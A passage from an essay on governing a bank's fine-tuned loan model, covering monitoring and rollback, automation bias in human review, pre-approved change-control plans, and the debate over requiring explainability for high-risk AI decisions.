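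Monitoring repayments can't show a bank whether its model rejects people who would have repaid, because the bank only sees repayments from applicants it approved. A model that wrongly rejects careful borrowers can therefore have an excellent repayment record. To check for this, the bank could approve a small random share of the borderline applicants the model would refuse, accept some losses, and see how many repay.

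If monitoring reveals serious harm, the bank may have to report it to a regulator, and it should be able to return to an earlier version quickly. LoRA makes this easy because the bank can switch adapters. Rollback changes only future decisions, so the bank must also use its log to find the applicants the faulty version refused and review their files again.

### How well people catch a model's errors

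Most rules rely on human review as a control, but the evidence for it is discouraging. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, accuracy still fell from about 82% to about 45%.

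In Green and Chen's *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), which included lending decisions, participants could not reliably judge the algorithm's accuracy or their own. They were recruited online, so trained loan officers might do better. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two did better alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks.

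If 120 of the bank's 1,000 recommended refusals were wrong and its officers caught 45% of them, 54 applicants would get their loans and 66 would still be wrongly refused. Their review is useful, but it isn't a reason to release a model that failed its tests.

A bank can measure how well its officers catch the model's errors by slipping old files with deliberately wrong recommendations into their queue and counting how many they correct. It can also ask officers to record their own judgment before they see the model's recommendation, so that it can't influence them. If the officers catch few of the planted errors, the bank should give them more time per file or reduce the model's role in decisions.

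### Approving future changes in advance

The bank will want to retrain its model as new loan files arrive. Because a full assessment each time would be slow and skipping assessment would be reckless, a change-control plan sets out in advance which updates the bank may make and the checks each update must pass.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts such plans for medical devices that use AI. The manufacturer describes the planned changes, how it will make and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the procedure and the updated device meets the agreed standards.

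Article 43(4) of the EU's AI Act has a similar rule. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, but for systems that continue to learn after release, changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment don't count as substantial. A model that the bank retrains every quarter may not count as continuing to learn, since it stays the same between retrainings, but the result should be the same because the Act's general definition of a substantial modification also excludes planned changes. The main difference is that the FDA reviews the manufacturer's plan, while a European bank assesses its own credit model and would therefore approve its own plan.

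Fine-tuning is hard to cover in these plans because even identical runs can produce different models. The bank's plan should therefore approve a procedure and a set of limits without assuming the outcome. For example, it might allow quarterly LoRA training on new files of the same kind, with the same starting model and settings, if the resulting model passes every lending test.

A new assessment should follow when the bank:

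- changes the starting model or the training method
- adds a new source of data, a new language or a new group of customers
- uses the model for another purpose, or lets it act without an officer
- sees a test or monitoring result outside the agreed limits.

Small changes can also add up. If each quarterly update is allowed to raise the share of recommendations that depend on the applicant's sex by one percentage point, the share could rise by eight points in two years. The bank should compare each update with the version it first assessed as well as with the previous one.

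### Controls for each tier

The following table synthesizes the evidence and official guidance, and no regulator has adopted it. "Mixed" means a control has worked in some experiments and failed in others, or has worked only for refusals.

| Control | Low tier | Medium tier | High tier | Experimental support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records of starting model, data and settings | Yes | Yes | Yes, enough to repeat the training | None found |
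| Selection of training data | Remove personal details | Score files and remove the riskiest | Also check which borrowers the selection leaves out | Mixed |
| Defence during training | Not needed | Optional | Only with an undefended version for comparison | Mixed |
| Repair of the finished model | If refusals have fallen | If refusals have fallen | As for medium, then repeat all lending tests | Mixed |
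| Guard model | Optional | Yes | Yes, with new tests after any change to it | Mixed |
| Tests before and after fine-tuning | Short general set | General and field-specific | Repeated runs, several judges and human readers | Yes, for finding safety drift |
| Outside review | Not needed | On a sample of models | Yes, with weights and training data | Mixed |
| Release gate | Team leader | Reviewer from another team | Senior manager, with every attempt on record | None found |
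| Logs, monitoring and rollback | Basic log | Monthly checks | Continuous checks and rehearsed rollback | None found |
| Human review | Spot checks | Unfavourable decisions | Unfavourable decisions, with planted errors to test reviewers | Mixed, since people miss many errors |
| Change-control plan | List of permitted updates | Limits for each update | Limits measured from the first version, approved outside the team | None found |

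## Should explainability be a condition of high-risk use?

A bank could apply every control proposed for its loan model and still not know why the model recommended refusing a particular applicant. Credit law already entitles the applicant to true reasons in many cases, but it lets the lender use any model whose reasons it can identify. An explainability condition would go further, because a bank that couldn't explain its model well enough would have to stop using it for loans. Supporters disagree about whether the model must be inherently interpretable or whether a post hoc explanation that the bank has tested is enough.

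### The case for a requirement

An applicant who knows that the bank refused her because of a missed payment in March can produce a receipt showing that she paid. If she knows only that a model rated her poorly, she can't tell what to contest. Reasons also help other people find faults. A loan officer who reads that the model relied on a postcode can ask why, and a regulator who finds the same reason in 300 files can investigate. A manager who must defend the reasons for each refusal can't just say that the model made the decision.

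Fine-tuning strengthens the case for requiring explainability. Testers look for the failures they expect, but some fine-tuned models have become less safe in only one language, and others have picked up traits from data that looked harmless. An explanation might expose a change that nobody had thought to test for.

In *Unlocking the Black Box*, Pavlidis (2024) makes an especially strong version of this case. He considers explainability a prerequisite for accountability, fairness, public trust and effective supervision. He argues that authorities cannot ensure that companies comply with the rules without clear explanations.

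Another argument for requiring explainability is that a bank has power over the people it refuses, so they may deserve reasons even when the decision is correct, much as a court owes the losing side a reasoned judgment. Making the bank's decisions more accurate would not replace giving those reasons.

### Where evidence about behaviour is enough

To contest a bank's decision, an applicant needs to know what counted against her. The bank can find this out by rerunning her application with changes. A full review by a person who ignores the model's recommendation could correct the decision without any explanation, but she would have to guess which evidence to send, so giving her reasons would still improve her appeal.

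Finding discrimination depends much more on comparisons between people. Suppose a bank refuses loans to women when their debts exceed 30% of income, and to men only above 40%. A woman at 35% could receive a letter that truthfully gives her debts as the reason. Nobody could see the unfairness from her letter alone, but it would be obvious from the results for both groups.

The *Application Paper on the supervision of artificial intelligence* (2025), from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS), makes a similar point. Neural networks can combine someone's address, job and shopping habits into a close substitute for ethnicity or gender without their programmers noticing. The IAIS therefore suggests that AI may require more emphasis on monitoring outcomes. Where the law permits, an insurer could do this by collecting data on its customers' protected characteristics or by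 using census data by postcode.

Accountability does not depend on an explanation either, since the law can hold a bank responsible for a model that nobody understands. IAIS likewise expects insurers to remain accountable whatever tools they use. An explanation matters more when a court or regulator has to decide whether the bank was careless, since that depends partly on what the bank knew. An examiner can test the model on pairs of applications, so Pavlidis's claim that authorities would have no way to ensure compliance without explanations is too strong.

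The fine-tuning argument for explainability is the hardest to answer with tests, because it concerns what testers overlook. But it supports interpretable models much better than post hoc explanations. If a bank retrains a scorecard and the penalty for high debts rises from 12 points to 15, anyone can see the change. If it retrains a chat model, the reasons the model drafts may sound exactly as they did before, even if its internal workings have changed.

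### Interpretable models for high stakes

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) proposes replacing opaque models instead of explaining them. She argues that a post hoc explanation can't match a model perfectly, because if it did, people could use the explanation instead of the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and the reader can't tell which.

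This is a good objection to explanations that approximate a model, such as LIME's fitted line. It is weaker against results from testing the model directly. If the bank lowers the debts on an application and the recommendation changes, that change is a fact about the model itself, though it reveals little about how the model treats other applicants.

Rudin suggests two possible rules, neither of which would ban opaque models outright. The stronger rule would prohibit them for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker one would require an organisation that introduces an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods are. She accepts that applying the stronger rule too broadly could discourage companies from working in areas where machine learning might help.

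The effect of an explainability requirement depends heavily on who has to prove what. The survey *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a version in which the deployer must prove that no interpretable model of similar accuracy exists, and predicts that opaque models would then rarely, if ever, make high-stakes decisions. That seems likely, since nobody can try every possible model. A fairer rule would require a serious search for an interpretable model. A bank, for example, could pay an outside team to build the best scorecard it can from the loan files used to train the bank's opaque model, then compare the two on files that weren't used to build either.

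*Explainable AI Policy* (Witzel, Gonnet and Snider, 2024), a paper for the Canadian think tank CIGI, recommends that policymakers define "no-go" zones for post hoc explanations, based on the type of use and its impact. In lending, policing and healthcare, it recommends allowing such explanations only as a last resort, if at all.

One of their examples also shows the limits of an interpretable model. The model approves a loan if the applicant's yearly salary in thousands of dollars, minus her age, exceeds 20. On a salary of $60,000, a 30-year-old scores 30 and gets the loan, while a 50-year-old scores 10 and does not. Because the rule is clear, people can see that it penalises older applicants, but someone still has to object to it.

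Witzel and colleagues also point out that nobody can grasp a linear rule with 50 or 100 terms. They propose a technique called Fiins, which picks out the few most predictive inputs, usually three to seven, before anyone builds the model. They consider the result interpretable whatever algorithm then uses those inputs. This goes too far, because a neural network can combine even five inputs in ways that nobody can follow. Witzel and both co-authors work for an AI company, PolyML, and their paper promotes the technique. They also leave out generative AI, so their proposals don't directly address a fine-tuned chat model.

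### Explanations fitted to the audience

IAIS takes a more flexible view. It says insurers should be able to explain outcomes meaningfully, especially when a system can materially affect customers or the insurer's solvency. A customer might get a plain explanation of what influenced her premium, while a supervisor would get technical details about the system's data and design. In fraud detection, an insurer might have to tell customers less, since a full explanation could help people cheat.

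An insurer could pair complex models with explanation tools such as SHAP and LIME, use only simple models, or use complex models only to challenge and refine traditional ones. IAIS accepts that the desired level of explanation may be impossible for models that combine text, images and other unstructured data. In that case, the insurer should consider guardrails or human oversight or, if the risk is high, a simpler model.

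This advice suits an industry with many different uses, but it leaves the hardest choice to the company. An insurer with an opaque model for a high-risk use could add human oversight or replace the model. Adding oversight is usually easier, but people are poor at catching a model's errors.

The paper's sample explanations also vary in usefulness. One tells a customer that driving history had a 40% impact on her premium, vehicle type 30% and location 20%. She learns what mattered but not whether the insurer has recorded her driving history correctly. In another, a chatbot reports that it is 85% confident and offers to connect the customer to a person. That may help the customer, but it doesn't explain the chatbot's answer. IAIS partly makes up for this by asking for a way to correct the data and reach a human, which may be more useful to customers than the percentages.

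### Opaque models under safeguards

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, writing for the BIS institute in a personal capacity, start from a similar position but would allow explicit exceptions. A supervisor could let a bank use a model that falls short of the explainability standard if it performs "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones. They argue that banning such models could stop banks from managing risk well and serving their customers better.

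The exception would be narrow. The model's explainability gap would have to be limited, and the supervisor would consider how risky the use is. The bank might have to test often whether the model gives stable results, let outsiders repeat the tests, and monitor the model's output. Automatic circuit breakers could stop the model in extreme situations. Where a failure could seriously harm customers or the bank, the bank would have to be ready to quickly stop using the model.

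When a bank uses an opaque model to calculate how much capital it must hold, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest allowing the model only for certain kinds of risk or setting a stricter minimum on the result. For example, if the standard method required €100 million and the model only €60 million, a floor of 80% of the standard amount would make the bank hold €80 million. This would protect depositors if the model underestimated risk, but it wouldn't help an applicant whom the same model wrongly refused.

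The invented bank's loan model probably wouldn't qualify for an exception, because its explainability gap is too large to count as limited. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues themselves expect that large language models' lack of explainability may confine them to low-risk activities.

### Tested performance in medicine

Some medical researchers would put performance ahead of explainability. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that current explanation methods are unlikely to build trust, make decisions transparent or reduce bias in the care of individual patients. They recommend rigorous validation, including on data from outside the developer's institution, and caution against requiring explainability for models in clinical use.

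The history of medicine partly supports this view. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials proved them wrong. A treatment can therefore work even if no one can explain it, and doctors can do harm by relying on a convincing explanation. But unlike aspirin, a fine-tuned model can change whenever someone retrains it, so a hospital would need to validate it again each time.

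Validation can miss dangerous flaws, as a case from pneumonia care shows. A neural network predicted patients' risk of death more accurately than the alternatives, but rated people with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. Hospitals normally sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, which lowered their death rate. The prediction was correct for patients who received this care, so testing the network on past records would not have exposed the problem. If a hospital had used the network to decide who could go home, asthma patients might have died.

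Caruana and colleagues, who reported the case in 2015, preferred a model in which they could see and correct how asthma affected the predictions. A defender of validation can rightly reply that the hospital should have tested the network on the actual decision, which was who needs intensive care. But someone has to notice the mismatch before patients are at risk, and a readable model makes it easier to notice. A loan model trained on repayments could make the same mistake if people with irregular incomes had repaid well only because the bank asked them for guarantors.

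*The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) argues that choosing a more accurate but opaque model can lead to deaths if people misuse its output, because the benefit to patients depends on how they and their doctors interpret that output. The paper responds to critics of interpretable medical AI, who have called the preference for simpler, less accurate models a "lethal prejudice".

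### How much accuracy interpretable models lose

Rudin reports that simple models often perform about as well as complex ones on properly prepared tabular data with meaningful columns, such as income and debts. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Understanding the models helped her team correct the data, which improved the predictions much more than the choice of algorithm did.

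Researchers can search for a short model directly. Rudin describes a method that chooses the model with the lowest value of

share of cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

where λ is the accuracy the designer would give up to remove one rule. If λ is 0.01, a six-rule model that gets 20% of cases wrong scores 0.26, and a three-rule model that gets 22% wrong scores 0.25. The method prefers the shorter one. Finding the best model is a hard computational problem, though one such program solved it in under a minute for criminal records from Broward County, Florida.

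The resulting model predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years from three rules about age, sex and earlier offences. Its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, a commercial risk score used by US courts and based on more than 130 factors. Having fewer inputs also reduces the chance of typing errors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain a mistake, compared with about 3% of forms with three.

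This comparison has limited relevance to language models. COMPAS is opaque mainly because its owner keeps it secret, and Rudin believes it would be interpretable if published. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a short list of rules can match a large neural network. The short model also isn't obviously fair, since its first rule predicts an arrest for every man aged 18 to 20, whatever his record.

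For text, the loss can be much larger because the meaning of a word depends on the words around it. Socher and colleagues reported in 2013 that a classifier that treats each word separately had 81.8% accuracy on a standard test of classifying sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Five years later, Devlin and colleagues reached 94.9% with BERT, a fine-tuned language model, cutting errors by more than two thirds.

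Much of the useful information in loan files is numerical. A bank could have a language model copy the income, debts and missed payments from each file into a form, ask an officer to check the entries, and let a scorecard make the recommendation. The bank would still use most of the model's reading ability, and the decision rule would be visible. It would lose information that doesn't fit the form, such as an applicant's explanation of why she missed payments while ill, unless an officer considered it separately.

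No good general figure exists for how much accuracy the bank would lose by using the scorecard. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite both the European Banking Authority, which sees a trade-off between performance and explainability, and a Canadian report that expresses doubt that complex models are always more accurate. The bank should measure the difference on its own files. If the scorecard's error rate were one percentage point higher, 100 more people would receive a wrong decision in a year with 10,000 applications. Their interests count too, even though the bank could not identify them from any explanation.

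### Whether explanations help people catch errors

An explanation requirement assumes that people will use explanations well. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority tested this assumption for credit decisions in an online experiment, described in *Credit where credit is due* (2025). Participants saw decisions by a credit-scoring algorithm and tried to identify errors. Some errors came from incorrect data about the applicant and others from a flaw in the algorithm's logic.

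The type of explanation significantly affected how well people judged the decisions. AFIA's *FCA releases Research Note on the role of AI in credit decisions*, a summary from an Australian finance industry group, reports that listing the data the algorithm had used made incorrect data harder to spot but helped people challenge flawed logic. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *FCA publishes research note on role of AI in credit decisions* (2025) reports that participants welcomed the extra information and felt more confident about disagreeing with the algorithm. Confidence is therefore a poor measure of whether an explanation works. Before a lender sends applicants their data, it should test with real customers whether the format helps them find mistakes.

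Professionals also struggle to use explanations. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute breathing problems. Some of the AI predictions they saw came from a deliberately biased model, which might, for example, rate pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. Some clinicians also saw heat maps marking the parts of the X-ray behind each prediction. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time.

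| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 |

The heat maps reduced the damage from the biased model by only about two points, a difference that could be due to chance. They also didn't clearly make the clinicians more gullible. The experiment tested only one kind of explanation, and a written reason such as "the patient is over 80" would probably have exposed the bias better.

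A fluent written explanation can also mislead. Santa Clara University's *Beyond Explainability* recounts how IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended a chemotherapy drug for a patient whose cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes, although doctors used the drug only when it had. Watson cited a study of the drug's effectiveness to support the recommendation. The mistake was obvious in that case, but a citation could have made a less obvious one look more credible.

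Interpretable models can also fail to help the people who use them. In an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, cited in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, people estimated flat prices with a model's help. Those who could see the whole of a simple model were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing its large mistakes, possibly because they had too much to look at. Vaccaro and colleagues' review found no clear sign that explanations improved the joint performance of people and AI.

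These results weaken the argument that explanations make human review reliable. They matter less for an auditor, who can spend days on a model and compare thousands of decisions. They also don't affect the claim that applicants deserve true reasons. But a regulator that requires explanations to catch errors should ask for evidence that they help, such as a comparison of how many planted errors reviewers find with and without them.

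### The strictest demands on the least explainable models

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues noticed an ironic difficulty in supervisors' guidelines: opacity raises a model's risk rating, and a high rating brings stricter demands for explanation. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority, for example, counts a model's complexity towards its rating and names a lack of explainability as one source of complexity. Many of the requirements that then apply assume that someone understands the model.

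Suppose a bank gives lending 3 points for importance and adds up to 3 more for a model's opacity, with the high tier starting at 5. A scorecard that gets no opacity points scores 3, while a chat model that gets all 3 scores 6. The chat model must then meet the strictest requirements for explanation, even though it is less able than the scorecard to explain its decisions.

This is a contradiction only if the bank has no alternative. If a scorecard is good enough, the rating penalizes opacity and gives the bank a reason to choose the simpler model. If no simpler model works, as may be true for reading complex medical images, the same rule could block a useful model or encourage its owner to produce explanations that only look adequate.

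Supervisors differ on what to do when a bank can't fully understand a model it bought. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates states that such a model must not be considered fit for purpose. Read literally, this rule would exclude any large language model a bank gets from outside. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that Japan's Financial Services Agency accepts that validation may have to rely on the best information available.

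Part of the difficulty comes from using one rating for two purposes. The bank's duties to an applicant should depend on how the decision affects her, so it should give equally good reasons for a refusal whether it used a scorecard or a chat model. The amount of extra testing should depend on how opaque the model is, because faults are easier to miss in an opaque model. With separate ratings, a bank using a scorecard would still have to give reasons, and the owner of a chat model would face requirements it can meet.

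### Three rules for the bank's loan model

Suppose a bank receives 10,000 loan applications a year. Its model recommends refusing 1,000 of them, and 120 of those recommendations are wrong. A regulator could ban opaque models in lending, require a faithful explanation of each refusal, or require banks to test their models' performance and give applicants a way to appeal.

| Rule | Main cost | Would catch | Could miss |
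|---|---|---|---|
| Ban opaque models | Any loss of accuracy, and the work of building a scorecard | Open use of postcodes, unwanted changes after retraining, false reasons in letters | Wrong data, and unfair effects of rules that look reasonable |
| Require a faithful explanation | Extra tests of each refusal, and new decisions where no reason holds up | False reasons in letters, and postcodes that change a decision | Unequal treatment behind true reasons, and influences nobody tests |
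| Require tested performance and an appeal | Repeated tests, and staff to review appeals | Unequal results between groups, and worse performance after retraining | Errors affecting people who don't appeal, and failures outside the tests |

The drawbacks of a ban depend almost entirely on how accurate the scorecard is. If it is as accurate as the chat model, the bank loses little except convenience, but if it is less accurate, the bank will make more wrong decisions about applicants. A ban would also apply to opaque models regardless of their test results, which is hard to justify where the opaque model is clearly better.

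Meeting a requirement for faithful explanations would take less computing power than it might seem. If the bank reran each of the 1,000 refused applications 30 times with different changes, it would need 30,000 extra runs, most taking seconds. Staff time matters more. If the tests found no stable reason for 100 refusals and an officer spent an hour deciding each one afresh, that would take 100 hours a year, which seems a modest amount of work to avoid sending people false reasons. The requirement would fail if regulators accepted the model's own written reasons without such tests.

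Performance testing is the best protection against unfairness that appears only across many decisions, but the right to appeal helps fewer people than its supporters might hope. Suppose 120 applicants are wrongly refused loans, one in ten appeals, and reviewers correct three quarters of those cases. Only nine people get their loans. Good explanations of the refusals could persuade more people to appeal and help them send the right evidence. If 30% appealed and reviewers corrected the same share of cases, 27 would get their loans.

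The third rule alone would also fall short of existing credit law. For this bank, the second and third rules work better together, because accurate letters can hide unequal treatment, and a false letter can go unnoticed when group results are good. Rudin's weaker proposal would add little cost. It would require the bank to publish how well the best scorecard did on the same files before using the chat model at all. Customers and supervisors could then judge whether the difference was worth losing a decision rule they could read.
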